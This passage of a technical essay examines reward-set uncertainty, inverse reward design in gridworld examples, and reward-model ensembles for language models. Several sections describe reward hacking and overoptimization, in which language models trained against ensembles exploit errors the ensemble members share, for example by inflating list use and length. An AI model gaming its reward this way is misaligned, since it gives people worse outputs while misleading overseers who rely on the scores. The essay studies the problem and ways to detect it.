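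These translations hold for one uncertain weight with a normal posterior. With a heavier tail, the same number of samples or KL radius produces a much more cautious plan, as the Student's t column shows. With a uniform posterior, the range of θ ends at −6.9, so no number of samples, tail fraction or KL radius makes the robot take the detour. With several uncertain weights, the radius in standard deviations still translates the same way, but an ellipsoid with that radius covers less of the posterior probability.

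The break-even size also helps an engineer who has no good way to choose a size. In the yard, the route depends only on whether the set includes values of θ below −10. The engineer can ask the designer whether crossing the patch could be as bad as ten extra steps, which is easier to answer than a question about nats. If the break-even size is far from any reasonable setting, the exact size doesn't matter. If it is close, the engineer knows what to find out. *Conformalized Decision Risk Assessment* (2025) also starts from a given decision, finds the outcomes for which it is optimal, and uses calibration data to compute an upper bound on the probability that it is suboptimal.

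### What calibration cannot promise

Calibration assumes that the held-out cases resemble those the robot will meet. Lavaland's training maps contain no lava, so a set can pass calibration on held-out decisions from those maps without including a large lava penalty. If the set consists of directions within some angle of a centre, its range of lava weights depends on how much people disagree about grass and dirt. If they agree perfectly, the angle is zero and the set contains only the centre's lava weight. A posterior, by contrast, keeps the prior's uncertainty about lava.

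If a share ε of the cases in deployment are of a new kind, a set with coverage γ on the old kind may cover only (1 − ε)γ of all cases. With 90% coverage and 20% new cases, that is 72%. Chen and colleagues allow for this by letting the adversary replace a share ε of the distribution, but the engineer usually has to choose ε before seeing any cases from deployment. The robot's own plans can also lead to new cases. If people avoid unfamiliar ground, the data contain no decisions about what lies beyond it, and a robot that takes shortcuts will soon get there.

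Average coverage can hide failures in rare situations even when nothing changes. If 2% of cases involve strange ground and the set fails in all of them, it can still reach 95% coverage overall by covering 97% of the rest. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) gives a conformal method whose coverage guarantee holds separately within each group chosen in advance. For 95% coverage, a conformal quantile needs at least 19 held-out cases in each group, so the engineer has to collect about 950 cases to get enough with strange ground. The engineer also has to think of the group beforehand, which Alice in the lava example did not.

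Statistics can estimate the risk at each size, but the decision-maker has to choose how much risk is acceptable. Zhou and Zhu leave the final choice to the decision-maker's preference between coverage and regret. In the yard, averaging over the worst 5% and the worst 1% leads to different routes from the same posterior, and no amount of calibration data would show that either fraction is wrong.

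## When the true reward lies outside the set

Every worst-case guarantee so far assumes that the set contains the true reward. The guarantee weakens gradually if the set only comes close. Let w\* be the true weights and w the nearest candidate in W. The true return is w·μ + (w\* − w)·μ, and the second term can lower it by at most the size of the gap times the dual norm of the feature expectations:

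$$w^* \cdot \mu(\pi) \;\ge\; \min_{w \in W} w \cdot \mu(\pi) \;-\; \text{dist}(w^*, W)\, \|\mu(\pi)\|_*.$$

In the yard, a set of θ values from −8 to 8 gives the shortcut a worst return of −18. The robot that takes it actually gets −19 if the true θ is −9 and −60 if the true θ is −50, but the planner's output is the same in both cases. A wrong weight for puddles does no harm if the robot's route has no puddles.

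A small sample can miss the true reward by chance. More draws will fix that, but not a set built on wrong assumptions.

### Features that can't express the true reward

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that inverse reward design can't be expected to work unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. They give the example of describing Lavaland's terrain by its red, green and blue colour values instead of by type. A linear reward in those three numbers probably couldn't represent the true reward well.

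The maps show the target in yellow, grass in green and lava in red. Yellow light is red plus green, so under any reward that is linear in red, green and blue, the target's reward equals lava's reward plus grass's reward. If the target is worth +1 and grass −0.2, lava has to be worth +1.2. Dirt is brown, which contains a little blue, so the blue weight can be adjusted to fit dirt as well. The reward then fits all three familiar terrains exactly, and the more the robot learns about them, the more certain it becomes that lava is better than the target.

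The weaker Lavaland results with classifier features have a related cause. The robot considered only rewards linear in 50 raw features, but the designer's reward applied to a classifier's labels, which are not a linear function of those features. The robot had to find linear rewards that matched the resulting behaviour and also work out how uncertain those rewards were. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that this matching is considerably easier when the designer's reward is linear in the raw features.

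A planner that receives only the labels is worse off. If the classifier labels a lava cell as target, the cell has the same features as a real target, so every candidate gives both the same reward. Likewise, if the robot's sensor records the strange patch in the yard as ordinary ground, the shortcut returns −10 under every candidate, however large the set.

### A wrong model of the designer's errors

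Inverse reward design also assumes that the designer's errors are random and independent. If they are systematic, more evidence can make the set of candidate rewards worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation and suggest modelling systematic errors in future work.

Suppose the patch in the yard is harmless when dry (θ = −2) but ruinous when wet (θ = −15). The designer gives several reports on the patch, picturing it dry each time, but the robot will cross it after rain. The planner starts from the usual normal prior and assumes each report has an independent error with standard deviation 4. If the reports average −2, the 95% intervals for θ are as follows.

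| Reports | 95% interval for θ | Shortcut's stated worst return | Shortcut's true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −5.4 to 2.4 | −15.4 | −25 |
| 15 | −3.8 to 0.1 | −13.8 | −25 |
| 99 | −2.8 to −1.2 | −12.8 | −25 |

Each additional report makes the planner more confident in the wrong answer. If the model also allows for an error that all the reports share, with standard deviation 8, the lower end of the interval stays at about −7.4 however many reports there are. The interval still excludes −15, which was already very unlikely under the prior, but the evidence no longer narrows the set around the wrong value.

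Conflicting evidence can reveal this kind of mistake, provided the planner doesn't simply average the sources. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe a woman who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. Inferring her reward from her words and inferring it from her choices will each give a confident answer, and at least one will be wrong. If the planner multiplies the two likelihoods, as Bayes' rule requires, every candidate has a very low likelihood under at least one source, and the rescaled result is likely to be meaningless. In the yard, suppose one source gives θ = 0 and another gives θ = −20, each with a standard deviation of 1. With a flat prior, the combined 95% interval runs from −11.4 to −8.6, which excludes both sources' estimates.

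Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose falling back on a broader distribution. One version assumes that at least one of the two sources has the right weight for each feature, so it keeps every combination of their weights. With k disagreements, this gives 2^k candidates. For a worst-case planner with linear rewards, this is the same as letting each disputed weight vary independently between the two sources' values, so even twenty disagreements are manageable.

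Widening the set also makes it less informative. In a simulated kitchen, one source gave cake a reward of 3 and toast 0, while the other gave cake 0 and toast 3. Both gave pasta 1. Mixing the weights produces a candidate that rewards only pasta, which neither source would have led the agent to make. An agent that had to keep pasta possible did not use the flour. An agent that considered only the behaviour the two sources would produce could start making dough, which both cake and toast need.

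### Reward-model ensembles

Developers who train several reward models for a language model are using a small sampled set. Even if five models were independent draws from a correct posterior, a fixed plan's true return would have a one-in-six chance of falling below the lowest return the five models give it. The models usually share most of their training, so they are not independent.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles against a known reward. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of a human judge to label pairs of responses. They then trained five much smaller reward models on the same labels, changing only the random seed, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. In some runs, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

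They first used the ensemble to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses to each prompt. The ensemble raised the final score from the large model by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with a single small model. With noisy labels, averaging the scores eventually led to overoptimization, in which the small models' scores keep rising while the true score falls. Taking the lowest score, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average, prevented this.

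When they trained the language model by reinforcement learning instead, these two rules reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the original model eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large to do the same, which noticeably lowered performance. Ensembles of four and five members performed about equally well.

These results are encouraging, but the test suited ensembles because it reversed labels at random. Real human judges can share biases, which can push all the models towards the same mistake.

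In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues used human preference data and varied more of the training. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The reward models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but those with different pretraining often disagreed about new responses. When two of them each chose the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time.

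The next table gives results for the largest models on summarizing online posts. It shows how often a separate, larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than one from the original language model.

| Reward used to choose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Average of five, same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Average of five, different pretraining | 90% |

Taking the lowest score was generally worse than the other rules, although with smaller models, cautious rules did slightly better than averaging on this task. Taking the lowest score also requires the reward models to share a zero point. Training on comparisons doesn't set one, because adding a constant to all of a model's scores for a prompt doesn't change the differences between them. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a training term that keeps the scores near zero.

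But all the ensembles failed when their members made the same mistake. In the assistant task, lists made up about 8% of the responses in the preference data, but about half of the language model's responses after it was trained against the ensemble. Summaries of online posts doubled in length, and a model trained for factual accuracy wrote short summaries that left out numbers. The members all scored these changes as improvements, so no rule for combining their scores could have penalized them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the training data but underestimate it further away, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

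### Why more members don't help when their errors agree

Suppose each member's error is the sum of an error common to all members and an independent error of its own. Averaging n members shrinks the independent part but not the common one. If any two members' errors have correlation ρ, the average is as accurate as the average of this many independent members:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)\rho}.$$

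| Correlation ρ | 5 members | 20 members | 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

At a correlation of 0.5, a hundred members are worth no more than two independent ones.

Planning by the lowest score doesn't solve this either. Suppose the patch's true weight is −15, but the members' estimates are scattered around −1 with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of five estimates is typically about −2.2, and the lowest of 100 about −3.5. The robot would need roughly 10^19 members before the lowest estimate reached −10. Extra members still make the planner more cautious wherever they disagree, so it can avoid harmless options while accepting the harmful one that every member misjudges.

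*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains this limit but doesn't remove it. It separates the error that all judges share from the errors specific to each judge, and notes that disagreement reveals only the latter. It also cites a proof that correlations between pairs of models can't determine how often all the models fail together. For example, if three judges are each wrong half the time and the errors of any two are independent, all three could be wrong together a quarter of the time or never.

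Changing the rule for combining scores does not correct an error that every member shares. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* shows that the average, the lowest score and the variance penalty are all limits or approximations of the entropic risk measure, which penalizes the adversary by η per nat. A very large η gives the average score, and a very small η gives the lowest. If every member gives the same score, the measure returns that score for any η.

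*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a language model trained on the average score of n reward models drawn independently from the same training process. The paper proves that, as n increases, the language model's true reward converges, at a rate of 1/√n, to what it would get from training on the process's average reward. The ensemble removes the problem if that average is correct, but if the average is biased, the language model learns the bias. The paper includes no new ensemble experiments.

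They also explain why small errors can have large effects. Under ideal training with a penalty λ for moving away from the original model, the probability of a response y is

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}.$$

If all members overrate a kind of response by 1, its odds rise by a factor of about 7 when λ is 0.5 and about 22,000 when λ is 0.1. By the same formula, if all members overrate lists by 2.4λ, the share of responses that are lists rises from 8% to 50%.

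Ensembles that take less computation may have more errors in common. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), ensembles are still the main way to estimate reward uncertainty in language-model training. To save computation, many developers build every member from one pretrained model, either by training only small additional parts for each member or by randomly switching off some of the model's connections (dropout). The members then share their pretraining, which Eisenstein and colleagues found most useful to vary. An ellipsoid around the weights of a reward model's last layer has the same weakness, because all the reward functions in it use the same features from pretraining.

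*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes reward hacking as making decisions with a misspecified model. On this view, drawing a larger sample from the model can't be enough, and the engineer has to change which reward functions the model allows.

### Wide priors for unseen features

If a feature never appears in training, the planner can keep a wide range of weights for it. In *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021) tested this with a simulated ground vehicle. A person drove it almost entirely on asphalt, in an area with grass but no mud. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning left the weight for mud at its starting value of zero, because nothing in the demonstrations changed it. Grass got −0.3, so the vehicle preferred mud to grass.

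The paper's own method computed a posterior over 64 reward functions, each of which gave every terrain a weight of −2, −1, 0 or 1. With a nearly uniform prior, mud got −0.69 and grass −0.26. The table gives averages over five runs for each of three test routes.

| Route | Share in mud, maximum entropy | Share in mud, Bayesian | Path length, maximum entropy | Path length, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
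| 1 | 31% | 21% | 327 | 336 |
| 2 | 17% | 0% | 267 | 436 |
| 3 | 90% | 0% | 465 | 455 |

Avoiding mud made the second route 63% longer but cost little or nothing on the others.

The caution came mostly from the list of allowed weights. The method gave the lowest weight, −2, to any terrain whose posterior was almost uniform, but mud's posterior fell just short of the threshold. The planner therefore used mud's posterior mean, and the four allowed weights already average −0.5. A slightly stricter threshold would have given both mud and grass −2, and the robot would no longer have preferred grass to mud. Ellis and colleagues also note that their method needs a feature that identifies the new terrain. In these tests, the simulator supplied perfect terrain labels.

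### Diverse candidates and an allowance for contamination

An engineer can also add candidates that the usual method would not produce. Eisenstein and colleagues did this by varying the pretraining, which takes a lot of compute, and even then the five models saw the same kind of text and the same preference data. This is easier in a gridworld, where adding one candidate with θ = −50 to the yard's set protects the robot from lava regardless of the posterior. But that candidate also sends the robot around every patch of odd-coloured gravel, so each addition needs a reason.

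A less drastic option is a contamination allowance, which lets the adversary replace a share ε of the posterior with any distribution. Chen and colleagues interpret ε as the probability that the source of information is unreliable. If θ cannot fall below −B, the robot switches to the detour at ε = 10/B. This threshold is 20% if the worst possible patch is as bad as 50 steps and 1% if it is as bad as 1,000.

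To avoid choosing B by hand, Chen and colleagues restrict contamination to the region they calibrate on held-out data, and add a separate limit for the rest. This works well when new cases resemble old ones. In the yard, however, the 95% region ends at −7.8, so contamination inside it could never make the robot take the detour.

An allowance also doesn't help with a danger that the features can't express, unless the engineer specifies where that danger is more likely. If the adversary can lower any route's return to the same floor with probability ε, every route loses about the same amount and the planner's choice hardly changes.

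### Updating the set when a new feature appears

Liampas tested a method that updates the posterior as the robot encounters new terrain. The robot collects the environments it encounters into batches. For each batch, the method selects a few reward functions, and a person says which one works best in each environment. The updated posterior becomes the starting point for the next batch, and a risk-averse planner controls the robot in the meantime.

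In one experiment, each of six batches introduced features that had been zero in all earlier environments. With five environments and two questions per batch, the method reached near-optimal performance after about 40 answers, compared with at most 30 when all the features were present from the start. While the robot was still uncertain, risk-averse planning roughly halved the variance of its return.

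A real deployment would probably need more answers. The simulated person answered using a true reward that was among the candidates, and the new features already had a place in the robot's feature list. Liampas points out that real people don't know their own reward function and would find it hard to judge one from its weights. Asking for a single answer per batch would be less work, but the posterior stayed uncertain when he tried this. The risk-averse planner also sometimes stayed near the start instead of heading for the goal, a problem he calls "blindness to success".

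### Checking the set

An engineer can start with the candidate that decided the plan. If the robot took the detour because of a very low θ, the engineer can ask the designer the break-even question. If the robot took the shortcut and the lowest θ was −1.5, the engineer should ask why the range was so narrow when no evidence involved the patch. When the class of rewards is rich, the worst one may be impossible to interpret. Liu and colleagues argue that their narrower set, built from a few named features, is easier to interpret.

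The engineer can compare simple statistics of a language model's responses with those of the preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues found the reward models' shared errors by tracking length, copying and the share of lists. When lists rise from 8% to 50% of responses, the reward models are scoring text unlike most of what people compared, so agreement between the models is weak evidence that their scores are right.

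The engineer can also repeat the tests with simulated designers, planting known rewards that each break one of the method's assumptions. The planted reward might depend on a feature missing from the list, or the simulated designer might always picture the patch dry. In the earlier example, the set built from three dry-weather reports ends at −5.4 and misses the planted value of −15. If 59 randomly planted rewards of one kind all fall inside their sets, the engineer can be 95% confident that the method misses fewer than 5% of that kind, though this result doesn't apply to other kinds.

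Finally, the engineer can build several sets from different assumptions and compare the plans.

| Assumption | Lowest θ | Shortcut's worst return | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal prior, three reports with independent errors | −5.4 | −15.4 | Shortcut |
| Normal prior, three reports that may share an error | −7.4 | −17.4 | Shortcut |
| Normal prior, no reports | −7.8 | −17.8 | Shortcut |
| No prior, only the designer's bound of −12 | −12 | −22 | Detour |

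Three of the four sets favour the shortcut, but all three use the same normal prior, so their agreement is no more informative than agreement between reward models with the same pretraining. The comparison is more useful if at least one set, or one judge of the result, relies on different evidence. Eisenstein and colleagues detected less reward hacking in their trained language models when they evaluated them with a reward model built from the same preference data than when they used a separate language model not trained on that data.
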